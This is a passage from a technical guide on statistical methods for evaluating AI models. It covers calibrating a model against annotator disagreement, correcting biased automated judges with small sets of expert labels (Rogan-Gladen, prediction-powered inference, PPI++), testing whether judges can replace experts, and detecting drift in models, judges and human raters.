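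The "softened" majority answers in the table require no extra labels. The method uses the model's average uncertainty to estimate how much people disagree, then takes that much probability from the majority answer and spreads it evenly over all the options. This fails when the model's uncertainty is a poor estimate of human disagreement. For one model that classified skin lesions, it reduced the error only from 17.0 to 15.5 points, while fitting to the annotators' answers reduced it to about 7. The annotators in the skin tests were simulated dermatologists, in a simulation that treated every lesion of a given type as equally ambiguous, so those figures are weaker evidence than the ones in the table.

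Most of these corrections use a model's raw scores, which many commercial systems don't provide. But one needs only a confidence figure and the annotators' answers. It replaces each level of confidence with the share of annotators who agreed with the model at about that level, and never maps higher confidence to lower agreement. It reduced the error to 0.72 points on the photographs and 2.65 on the sentence pairs. The same method should work with confidence that a model states in words.

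Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, worked out how much each source of improvement contributes. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that crowdworkers had identified as cyberbullying. Five people rated the severity of each comment, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. The researchers then measured how closely a model's probabilities matched the spread of ratings, using a version of the Brier score:

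| Step | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model trained on majority ratings | 0.294 |
| Temperature fitted to majority ratings | 0.182 |
| More flexible correction fitted to majority ratings | 0.164 |
| Correction fitted to the spread of ratings | 0.144 |
| Retraining on the spread of ratings, then correcting | 0.137 |

Even a model that knew how the whole population of raters would divide could not score zero, because each comment's five ratings are only a sample of that population. In simulation, the best achievable score was about 0.069. Simple temperature scaling closed half the gap between the starting score and that limit, and retraining added very little once the researchers had corrected the model. Fitting the correction to a single rating per comment gave a score of 0.146, nearly as good as fitting it to all five.

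Fitting a temperature to majority ratings helped in this study, but in an artificial example by Tao and colleagues it raised the error against a random annotator from 6.3 to 9.6 points. The results differ because the cyberbullying model began so overconfident that almost any reduction in confidence was an improvement, whereas in the artificial example, fitting to the majority labels raised the model's confidence and moved it further from the annotators. Bisharat and colleagues also found that fitting to the spread of ratings had no advantage over temperature scaling on two other datasets, about irony and abusive language.

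The cyberbullying model's uncertainty predicted which comments people would disagree about with an AUC of only 0.54, where 0.50 is chance, and none of these corrections changed that much. An evaluator who wants to know which cases divide experts still has to ask several experts about each one.

### Real ambiguity or mistaken experts

Matching the spread of expert opinion makes sense only if more than one answer is defensible. The severity of an insult, for example, may depend entirely on how people judge it. But a biopsy can usually show whether a skin lesion is malignant, and therefore which dermatologists were wrong. Tao and colleagues nonetheless describe disagreement between dermatologists as a permanent feature of the task.

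Suppose a panel splits 60/40 on each of 100 lesions, and biopsies later support the majority on 90 of them. A model that chooses the majority's answer with 60% confidence matches the panel's split, but it is underconfident by 30 points about the lesions. If the biopsies support the majority on only 50, the same model is overconfident by 10 points. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the panel's split alone. When a later finding, such as a biopsy result, will settle the question, the evaluator should score confidence against that finding and treat the split as a sign that the case needs more evidence.

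Many questions fall between these extremes. One ChaosNLI item describes an elderly woman who "crafts a design on a loom" and asks whether it follows that she is sewing. The 100 annotators split almost evenly between yes, no and can't tell. People weave on looms, so someone who knows about textiles has a good reason to answer no. Part of the split may therefore come from a lack of knowledge that a panel of weavers would not share, rather than from ambiguity in the question.

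When experts disagree, showing them the full record and asking again can help explain why. If they then agree, low confidence was appropriate for anyone who had only the original input. Evaluators can also ask the same experts the question again some weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. Experts who contradict themselves were probably guessing or careless, while those who give the same answer for the same reasons may be reading the question differently from their colleagues.

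In the irony dataset that Bisharat and colleagues used, men and women called nearly the same share of texts ironic, but the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of items. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance, since only a limited number of people in each group labeled each item. If the rest reflect stable differences in how men and women read a text, a single majority label would count one group's reading as an error, and a model that was confident in the other group's reading could appear well calibrated.

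## Correcting an automated judge with a small set of expert labels

Suppose a company wants to know what share of 10,000 answers from its model are acceptable. An automated judge can pass or fail every answer, but experts have time to label only 200. If those 200 are chosen at random, the experts' pass rate is an unbiased estimate, but it is less precise than the judge's pass rate, which is biased. Several statistical methods combine the two rates to calibrate the judge.

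All of these methods treat the expert labels as correct, so mistakes in the labels distort the judge's measured error rates, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

### Why the judge's pass rate is biased

A judge can reject acceptable answers or accept unacceptable ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. If 5,000 of the 10,000 answers are acceptable, it passes 4,750 of those and 2,000 of the others, so its pass rate is 67.5% when the true rate is 50%. In general, if θ is the true share of acceptable answers,

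pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

This judge overstates θ when fewer than about 89% of the answers are acceptable and understates it when more are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) that any imperfect judge that does better than chance has such a crossover point. The judge therefore overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, which shrinks the measured differences between them. With this judge, a real improvement of 10 points raises the pass rate by only 5.5 points. Judging more answers does not help, because the judge keeps making the same errors at the same rates.

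### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Medical screening has the same problem, since an imperfect test misstates how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to automated judges. Rearranging the formula above gives

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ

and solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

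If the judge passes 80% of the answers, the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.40 / 0.55, which is 72.7%. The formula subtracts the 40% of answers this judge would pass even if none were acceptable, then divides by 0.55 because each additional percentage point of acceptable answers raises the judge's pass rate by 0.55 points.

The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes acceptable and unacceptable answers equally often, whose pass rate contains no information about quality. When *J* is small, the correction magnifies every error in its inputs. For example, if a judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, *J* is 0.10, and a pass rate of 57% is corrected to 70%. If the experts' labels had put its specificity at 0.45, the corrected rate would be 40%, and at 0.55 it would be 80%. A five-point error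 in specificity is common when the labelled sample contains 60 unacceptable answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the true pass rate without needing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The true rate equals the judge's pass rate minus the average amount by which the judge's verdicts exceed the experts', with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. The evaluator calculates the judge's pass rate from all the answers and estimates the average excess from the labelled sample.

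Suppose the experts and the judge mark the 200 labelled answers like this:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 132 | 24 | 156 |
| **Judge fails** | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge passes 78% of the sample and the experts pass 70%, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high. The judge passes 80% of all the answers, and subtracting 8 points gives an estimate of 72%.

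The same calculation can also be read as a correction to the experts' figure. The judge's pass rate is 2 percentage points higher on the whole set than on the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly worse than average. Adding those 2 points to the experts' 70% again gives 72%.

### Choosing between them

If the judge often makes mistakes, its verdicts are a poor guide to whether the sample was unusual, so adding the full 2 points may be too much. PPI++, a refinement of the method, multiplies the difference by a weight chosen to minimise the uncertainty. With many judged answers, the best weight is close to the share of judge-passed answers that experts accept (132 of 156, or 85%) minus the share of judge-failed answers that they accept (8 of 44, or 18%), which here is 0.66.

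*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction also fits this pattern, with a weight of 1/*J*. In this sample the sensitivity is 94.3%, slightly below the 95% in the earlier example, so *J* is 0.54 and the weight is 1.84.

| Method | Weight | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Labels needed for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 70.0% | 3.2 | about 900 |
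| PPI++ | 0.66 | 71.3% | 2.6 | about 570 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 72.0% | 2.8 | about 660 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.84 | 73.7% | 4.1 | about 1,400 |

The last two columns assume that the judge has marked so many answers that its pass rate is practically exact. The label counts are for a 95% interval. As the judge gets worse, the PPI++ weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the experts' labels alone, while the Rogan-Gladen weight grows without limit. In this example, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge.

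Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting an automated judge with expert labels gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of expert labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are acceptable. At 90%, the correction helps only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are acceptable. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

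Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats chance, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated. They also tried the methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, using 10% of the votes (roughly 40 to 50) as labels. The average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. However, 45 votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. The judges had a *J* of only 0.14 to 0.46 and seem to have added little or no information to the votes.

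PPI++ is therefore the better default when experts can label a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labels come from an older batch with a different share of acceptable answers. Suppose half the answers in the old batch were acceptable and the judge in the first example passed 67.5%, which is 17.5 points too many. In the new batch, 80% are acceptable and the judge passes 84%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 17.5 points and gives 66.5%, which is too low because the new batch has fewer bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55, or 80%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

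Both methods can be used for more than simple pass rates. Lee and colleagues extend Rogan-Gladen to grades with several levels, although each extra level adds more error rates to estimate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to search results, where people label single documents but the score applies to a whole list.

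### Confidence intervals

Because the judge marked 10,000 answers, an interval based only on its 80% pass rate would extend less than one percentage point either side, but it would be in the wrong place. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals hardly ever contained the true rate, except near the crossover point where the judge's errors cancel.

A valid interval has to include the uncertainty from the expert sample. For prediction-powered inference with *N* judged answers and *n* labelled ones,

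standard error² = variance of the judge's verdicts / *N* + variance of (judge − expert) / *n*

In the example, the judge scores 24 answers 1 point higher than the experts do and 8 answers 1 point lower, so the differences have a variance of 0.154. The standard error is √(0.16/10,000 + 0.154/200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 66.5% to 77.5%. Nearly all of that width comes from having only 200 expert labels, so having the judge mark another 10,000 answers would not visibly narrow it.

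For Rogan-Gladen, the interval also has to reflect how well the labels pin down the judge's error rates:

standard error² = [*p*(1−*p*)/*N* + (1−θ)²·*s₀*(1−*s₀*)/*n₀* + θ²·*s₁*(1−*s₁*)/*n₁*] / *J*²

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate, *s₀* and *s₁* are its specificity and sensitivity, and *n₀* and *n₁* are the numbers of labelled answers that experts failed and passed. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate before using the formula, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

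These formulas become unreliable with very few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can then do worse than using the labels alone. The software package it describes requires at least 15 labelled items before it reports corrected statistics. In the paper's simulations, standard tests on uncorrected judge scores found differences that did not exist.

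Fiedler instead uses the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data and takes the interval from the spread of the results. The evaluator has to resample the labelled and unlabelled answers separately. When two models have answered the same questions, the evaluator also has to keep their answers to each question together when resampling, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

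### Which answers to label

The Rogan-Gladen formula shows where extra labels help most. The judge in the first example is much less reliable on unacceptable answers, but a random sample of 200 would contain only about 55 of them. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best split:

*n₀* / *n₁* ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

This gives 0.25 × √8, or 0.71, which means about 83 unacceptable answers and 117 acceptable ones. This split lowers the standard error modestly, from 4.1 points to 3.8. To get the error rates that the rule requires, they suggest a pilot of about ten answers of each kind.

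Evaluators don't know in advance which answers the experts will reject, so they may choose answers by the judge's verdict instead, which distorts the error rates. Suppose experts label 100 answers that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, and accept 86 of the first group and 18 of the second. The judge's sensitivity appears to be 86/104, or 83%, when it is really 95%, and its specificity appears to be 82/96, or 85%, when it is really 60%. Using these figures in the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a badly wrong answer.

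The remedy is the weighting used earlier for emergencies in a clinic's messages. The judge passed 80% of all answers and failed 20%, so the estimate is 0.80 × 86% + 0.20 × 18%, or 72.4%. With a random sample, this calculation gives practically the same result as PPI++ and may be the easiest version to explain to a colleague. The best split for estimating the overall rate in this example is about 156 passed answers and 44 failed ones, close to the 160 and 40 expected from random sampling. Labelling more of the failed answers makes sense mainly when the evaluator also wants to know how often the judge rejects good work.

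### Reusing labels for another model

An evaluator can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's answers and reuse them for later models only if the judge errs at the same rates on each model. The evaluator can't assume this, because judges tend to grade models that resemble them more leniently.

Suppose a new model writes more persuasive wrong answers, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If 70% of the new model's answers are acceptable, the judge passes 95% of those and 60% of the rest, for a pass rate of 84.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old specificity gives 80.9%, nearly 11 points too high. The extra false passes add only 6 points to the judge's pass rate, but the correction divides by a *J* of 0.55, which almost doubles the error.

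Fiedler tested the practice on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. The answer key supplied the true labels. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Source of labels | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
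|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rates | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Each model (twice as many labels) | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | Each model (same total as Qwen only) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Reusing the labels for Qwen's answers turned a small lead for Gemma into a large and apparently certain deficit, which was much worse than making no correction. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead without extra labelling, although its interval still did not contain the true lead.

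Comparing *J* between the models would have exposed the problem in biology, but that check is not always enough. In mathematics, the two models were practically equal and the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance, yet the Rogan-Gladen correction with Qwen's labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. In law, Mistral Large passed about 70% of each model's answers when only about a third were right. These two overestimates nearly cancelled, so the raw comparison between the models was almost exactly correct by luck.

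An evaluator therefore needs some expert labels for each new model's outputs, which reduces the saving from using an automated judge. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, and the difference in *J* between models. If *J* is low or differs between models, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim.

Replacing the judge takes much less work than adding a model. The experts' labels on the old answers remain valid, so the evaluator only has to run the new judge on those answers and recalculate. The same applies after a change to the judge's prompt, which can affect its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that a judge passed more answers when most of the graded examples in its prompt were passes, but did not become correspondingly strict when most were fails. A judge can also change without the evaluator doing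 anything, for instance when its provider updates the model.

### Agreement with experts, and between experts

A correction improves the estimated average but doesn't change individual verdicts. Evaluators who want to rely on individual verdicts usually check whether the judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

The largest public test of this kind uses OpenAI's HealthBench medical conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the test's 60,896 verdicts, in which 186 physicians judged whether model replies met particular criteria. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", this disagreement rate implies a kappa of just under 0.4.

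HealthBench scores graders by macro F1, a measure of agreement that weights "met" and "not met" equally, even though "met" is far more common. The original grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, on the same verdicts. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, checked its graders on 52 cases that overlap with the original data.

Other tests cover office work. In *GDPval*, an automated grader chose between two pieces of work, a comparison that took human experts over an hour on average. *MKA* (2026) applies *GDPval*'s agreement measure to narrower pass-or-fail criteria on professional tasks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares scores on business case questions.

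| Test | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, in *MeditronFO* | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| HealthBench, in *JHealthBench-L* | Macro F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| *GDPval* | Same preference | 66% | 71% |
| *MKA* | Same verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |

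Whether the HealthBench graders match physicians depends on which cases are compared, and 52 cases is a small sample. A judge can also agree with experts more than they agree with each other without knowing more than they do. In the Japanese study, two physicians scored about 0.76 against each other but 0.86 and 0.90 against the final answer reached after their disagreements were settled. A judge that reproduced the experts' shared view without their individual mistakes would likewise agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other, even on questions where the shared view is wrong.

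The choice of measure can also make a judge look better than it is. The *MKA* judge disagrees with a human on 3.8% of criteria, about 19 times the 0.2% rate at which humans disagree with each other, yet its agreement with humans is 96.4% of the agreement between humans. By disagreement rate, *GDPval*'s grader looks much closer to human performance, at 34% against 29% between experts, because experts often disagree about whole pieces of work. OpenAI still does not consider it a full substitute for experts, and marks 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable by it, some because they need internet access or software that the grader lacks.

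Agreement figures also do not measure the direction of errors. The judge in the business study was 6.4 points more lenient than the human graders on average. Differences between individual experts tend to average out over many answers, but a judge's leniency does not, so it has to be corrected even if the judge agrees with humans as well as they agree with each other. Leniency can also vary within one benchmark. *MeditronFO* found that its grader gave the same model lower marks than OpenAI's grader had on one part of HealthBench and higher marks on others, so subtracting a constant would not make the scores comparable.

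*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) set a formal threshold for accepting an automated grader. Three senior physicians graded replies to 159 items, and the researchers scored each physician against a reference built from the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements. They accepted the automated grader if its score was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with less data, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval. A better test would require positive evidence that the grader is good enough.

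### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed such a test. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The evaluator sets one annotator aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the judge agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. A tie counts in favour of both. The evaluator then repeats this for each annotator.

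Suppose three experts label 100 items. The judge matches the other two experts better than expert A does on 10 items, A matches them better on 15, and the judge and A tie on 75. The judge is therefore at least as good as A on 85 items, and A is at least as good as the judge on 90, which puts the judge 5 points behind. The test allows a margin because a judge is so much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend 20 points when the judge would replace experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowdworkers. The standard error here is 5 points, so the judge's deficit is three standard errors inside the 20-point margin, and the judge counts as beating A. With a 10-point margin, the result would be inconclusive and the judge would not count as beating A. To pass overall, the judge has to beat at least half the annotators, after a correction for running several tests at once.

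The margin is chosen based on cost, and the one used for experts is generous, so a judge can pass while being worse than every expert on the panel. The test also rewards conformity, since its ideal judge on a yes-or-no question always predicts the majority's answer.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some form of prompt. But on images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features involving colour and did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge can therefore pass a task overall and still assess some features poorly.

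The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which busy experts often can't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples, and the judge passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so any drop in alpha must be less than 0.04.

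Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because each judge had up to five attempts on the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and substituting even the best judge lowered it to 0.61. About 100 items were often enough to reach a verdict.

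One image dataset had independent correct labels, so the researchers could check whether passing the test was related to accuracy. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. The test is unreliable when people barely agree, because a bad judge can then lower agreement only slightly. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

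A judge can pass either test and still have a raw pass rate that is too biased to report. Suppose experts disagree with one another on 10% of answers, in no consistent direction. The judge also disagrees with them on 10%, but always by passing answers they would fail. It could then appear to agree with the experts as well as they agree with one another, while overstating the pass rate by 10 points.

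## Detecting drift and finding what changed

Suppose an automated judge passed 82% of a chatbot's answers in spring and 76% in autumn. The chatbot may have become worse, its users may have started asking harder questions, or the judge may have become stricter. If people grade the answers or supply the labels used to correct the judge, their standards may have changed too. An evaluator first has to establish that the drop is larger than chance would explain, and then find out which of these changes caused it.

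### One score, four possible causes

An evaluator can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, which requires saved copies of the old prompts and answers.

| Possible cause | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The model | Run the old prompts through the current model, and have one version of the judge score the old and new answers |
| The automated judge | Have the current judge score the old answers again |
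| The human raters | Have the current raters score the old answers again without seeing the old scores |
| The inputs | Compare the current model's results on old and new prompts, and collect fresh expert answers on the new ones |

Suppose the autumn judge passes 78% of the saved spring answers. The same answers scored 82% before, so the judge has become stricter by 4 points. The company then runs the spring prompts through the autumn chatbot, and the autumn judge passes 81% of the results, so the chatbot has improved by 3 points on those prompts. On the autumn prompts, the same chatbot and judge produce the 76% that caused concern, so the change in what users ask lowered the score by 5 points. Together the changes (−4, +3 and −5) make up the 6-point fall. Going back to the spring chatbot would probably have lowered the score further.

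Each of these comparisons has its own sampling error. The split can also depend on the order of the steps, for example if the new judge is stricter only about a topic that has recently become common.

Fresh expert answers help explain the 5-point fall. If experts also agree with one another less on the autumn prompts, the questions have probably become harder for everyone. If the experts agree as often as before but the chatbot agrees with them less, it is probably handling the new kind of question badly. Rerunning old prompts can't distinguish these two cases, because the old prompts don't contain the new questions.

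When correct answers are slow to arrive, a hospital can monitor the inputs alone, for example by checking whether its patients' average age has changed. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues reviewed 39 sources in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024) and warn that the link between such changes and a model's performance is highly unpredictable. Outcomes can also mislead once staff act on a model's warnings, as with CHARTwatch, because treatment that prevents an illness makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Only nine of the 39 sources indicated that anyone had tested or used their methods in clinical practice.

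A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

### A test made only of prime numbers

The best-known study of drift in a language model also shows how a poor reference set can exaggerate drift. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether a number was prime. In the result that attracted most attention, GPT-4 answered correctly for 97.6% of 500 numbers in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over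 Time*.

All 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical essay published soon afterwards, describes a second test on 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so a test using only those composites would have shown a large improvement.

In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version correctly identified 499 of the composites but also called 488 of the primes composite. The fall is still large, and its apparent conflict with the essay may come from the different composites used in the two tests. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were divisible by 2, 3 or 5. If the March version did as well on primes as in the original test, it recognised about 70% of these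 composites. The essay's test used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, which removed the easy cases.

| Test numbers | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | Collapse |
| 500 primes and 500 random composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | Large fall |
| 500 primes and 500 composites without small factors | about half | about half | Almost none |

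GPT-4's behaviour had changed, whichever numbers one uses. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, but the June version had stopped writing out the steps, so the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. Asking for steps raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. The essay distinguishes this kind of change from a loss of ability, and makes the same point about the study's original programming test. In that test, the June version added text around its code, so the output no longer ran as it stood. The study counted this as a failure, although nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

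An expert reference set can have the same flaw. The 300 radiology reports described earlier all contained an error, so a model that began flagging every report would seem to have improved on them. A set for detecting drift needs cases with each possible answer, and evaluators should report accuracy separately for each. They also need to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. Kaplan notes that a later version of the ChatGPT study reported that the same model version gave contradictory answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

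### Trend scoring

Testing organisations faced the same problem with human graders long before language models. When they reuse an essay question, they need to know whether this year's graders apply the same standard as last year's. In *trend scoring*, this year's graders rescore a selection of last year's responses, and the organisation compares the two sets of scores. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) points out that replacing one automated scoring engine with another raises the same issues. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) proposed monitoring both human graders and scoring software for changes in how strictly they score.

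Because the responses have not changed, a change in their average score shows that the grading has changed, as long as the organisers picked the responses at random. Often they pick them by their old scores instead, for instance an equal number with each mark. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) explains that if few responses earned the top mark, a random selection would contain too few of them to check how the new graders treat excellent work.

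Donoghue and Sgammato show the danger with three examples of 100 responses, each scored 1 or 2. Their published table seems to have its row and column labels swapped, because its title says that the row probabilities are identical and only the selection differs, which is true only if the rows are the old scores. Read that way, the examples are:

| Old scores in the selection | New scores of the old 1s | New scores of the old 2s | Old average | New average | Graders appear |
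|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 25 ones, 25 twos | 25 ones, 25 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | unchanged |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 5 ones, 5 twos | 45 ones, 45 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | harsher by 0.4 |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 40 ones, 40 twos | 10 ones, 10 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | more lenient by 0.3 |

In all three examples, the new graders give a 1 to half the responses with each old score and a 2 to the other half, so only the selection differs. Yet a paired t-test, the usual way to compare the averages, detects no change in the first example and highly significant changes in opposite directions in the other two (6.8 and 4.7 standard errors).

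This happens because scores depend partly on luck. A response with the top mark may have deserved it or been graded generously, and a second grader with exactly the same standards will mark some of these responses lower. In a selection of mostly top marks, nearly all the changes will be downward.

The graders in those examples do no better than chance, but good graders produce the same effect on a smaller scale. In an example by McClellan and colleagues, the first grader passes 80% of responses, and a second grader confirms 90% of the passes and 60% of the fails. The graders' standards stay the same, but the results depend on which responses the organisers select for regrading. If they select passes and fails in the original proportions, the pass rate stays at 80% and kappa is 0.50. If 90% of the selected responses had passed, the pass rate falls from 90% to 85% on regrading, and kappa is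 0.41. If 70% had passed, the pass rate rises from 70% to 75%, and kappa is 0.525.

To correct for the selection, the organisers compare responses that had the same first score. This *conditional analysis* requires that a sample of responses received a second, independent score on the first occasion. Among responses that first scored 2, for example, the organisers compare the second scores from last year's graders with the scores from this year's graders. They do this for every first score and combine the results.

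Suppose experts judged a chatbot's answers in spring, with second opinions on a random sample, and rated a selection of the same answers again in autumn:

| First spring verdict | Second spring expert passes | Autumn expert passes | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| Fail | 40% | 25% | −15 |

In spring, 80% of the first verdicts were passes. When the experts judged a selection of the same outputs again in autumn, 10% of the passes became fails and 15% of the fails became passes. Weighted by the spring proportions, the experts have become harsher by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, or 5 points. But if the autumn selection contained equal numbers of passes and fails, its pass rate would have risen from 50% to 52.5%, and a simple comparison would suggest that the experts had become slightly more lenient.

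To test whether such a change could be due to chance, Donoghue and Sgammato calculate

*E* = Σ *w_k*·(*a_k* − *b_k*) / √(Σ *w_k*²·*s_k*²)

Here *k* is the first score, *w_k* is the share of responses that received that score on the first occasion, *a_k* and *b_k* are the average second scores on the first and second occasions, and *s_k* is the standard error of the difference between *a_k* and *b_k*. If each percentage in the example is based on 100 ratings, the 11-point change has a standard error of 4.2 points and *E* is 2.6. An *E* above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

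In simulations with 50 to 1,000 responses, Donoghue and Sgammato found that only the conditional analysis was effective. A version that used the order of the scores instead of their averages detected drift almost as often; the best measures of each kind differed by 1.8%.

The main lesson for an AI evaluator is to collect second expert opinions at the start, because nobody can obtain them later, when the experts' standards may have changed. It is also sensible to mix the old answers with new ones so the experts don't know which are part of the check. Experts who work with an AI assistant every day may gradually adopt its habits, and rescoring old answers is one of the few ways to detect this.

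### When a new judge replaces an old one

An automated judge can change much more abruptly than a panel of people. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT scored the same eight saved Gemini outputs under three versions of the judge's prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with one version, 8 with the next and 10 with the last. The sample is very small, but the outputs were identical each time, so the whole change came from the prompt. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that choices such as the model or the wording of a prompt could shift text-labelling results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

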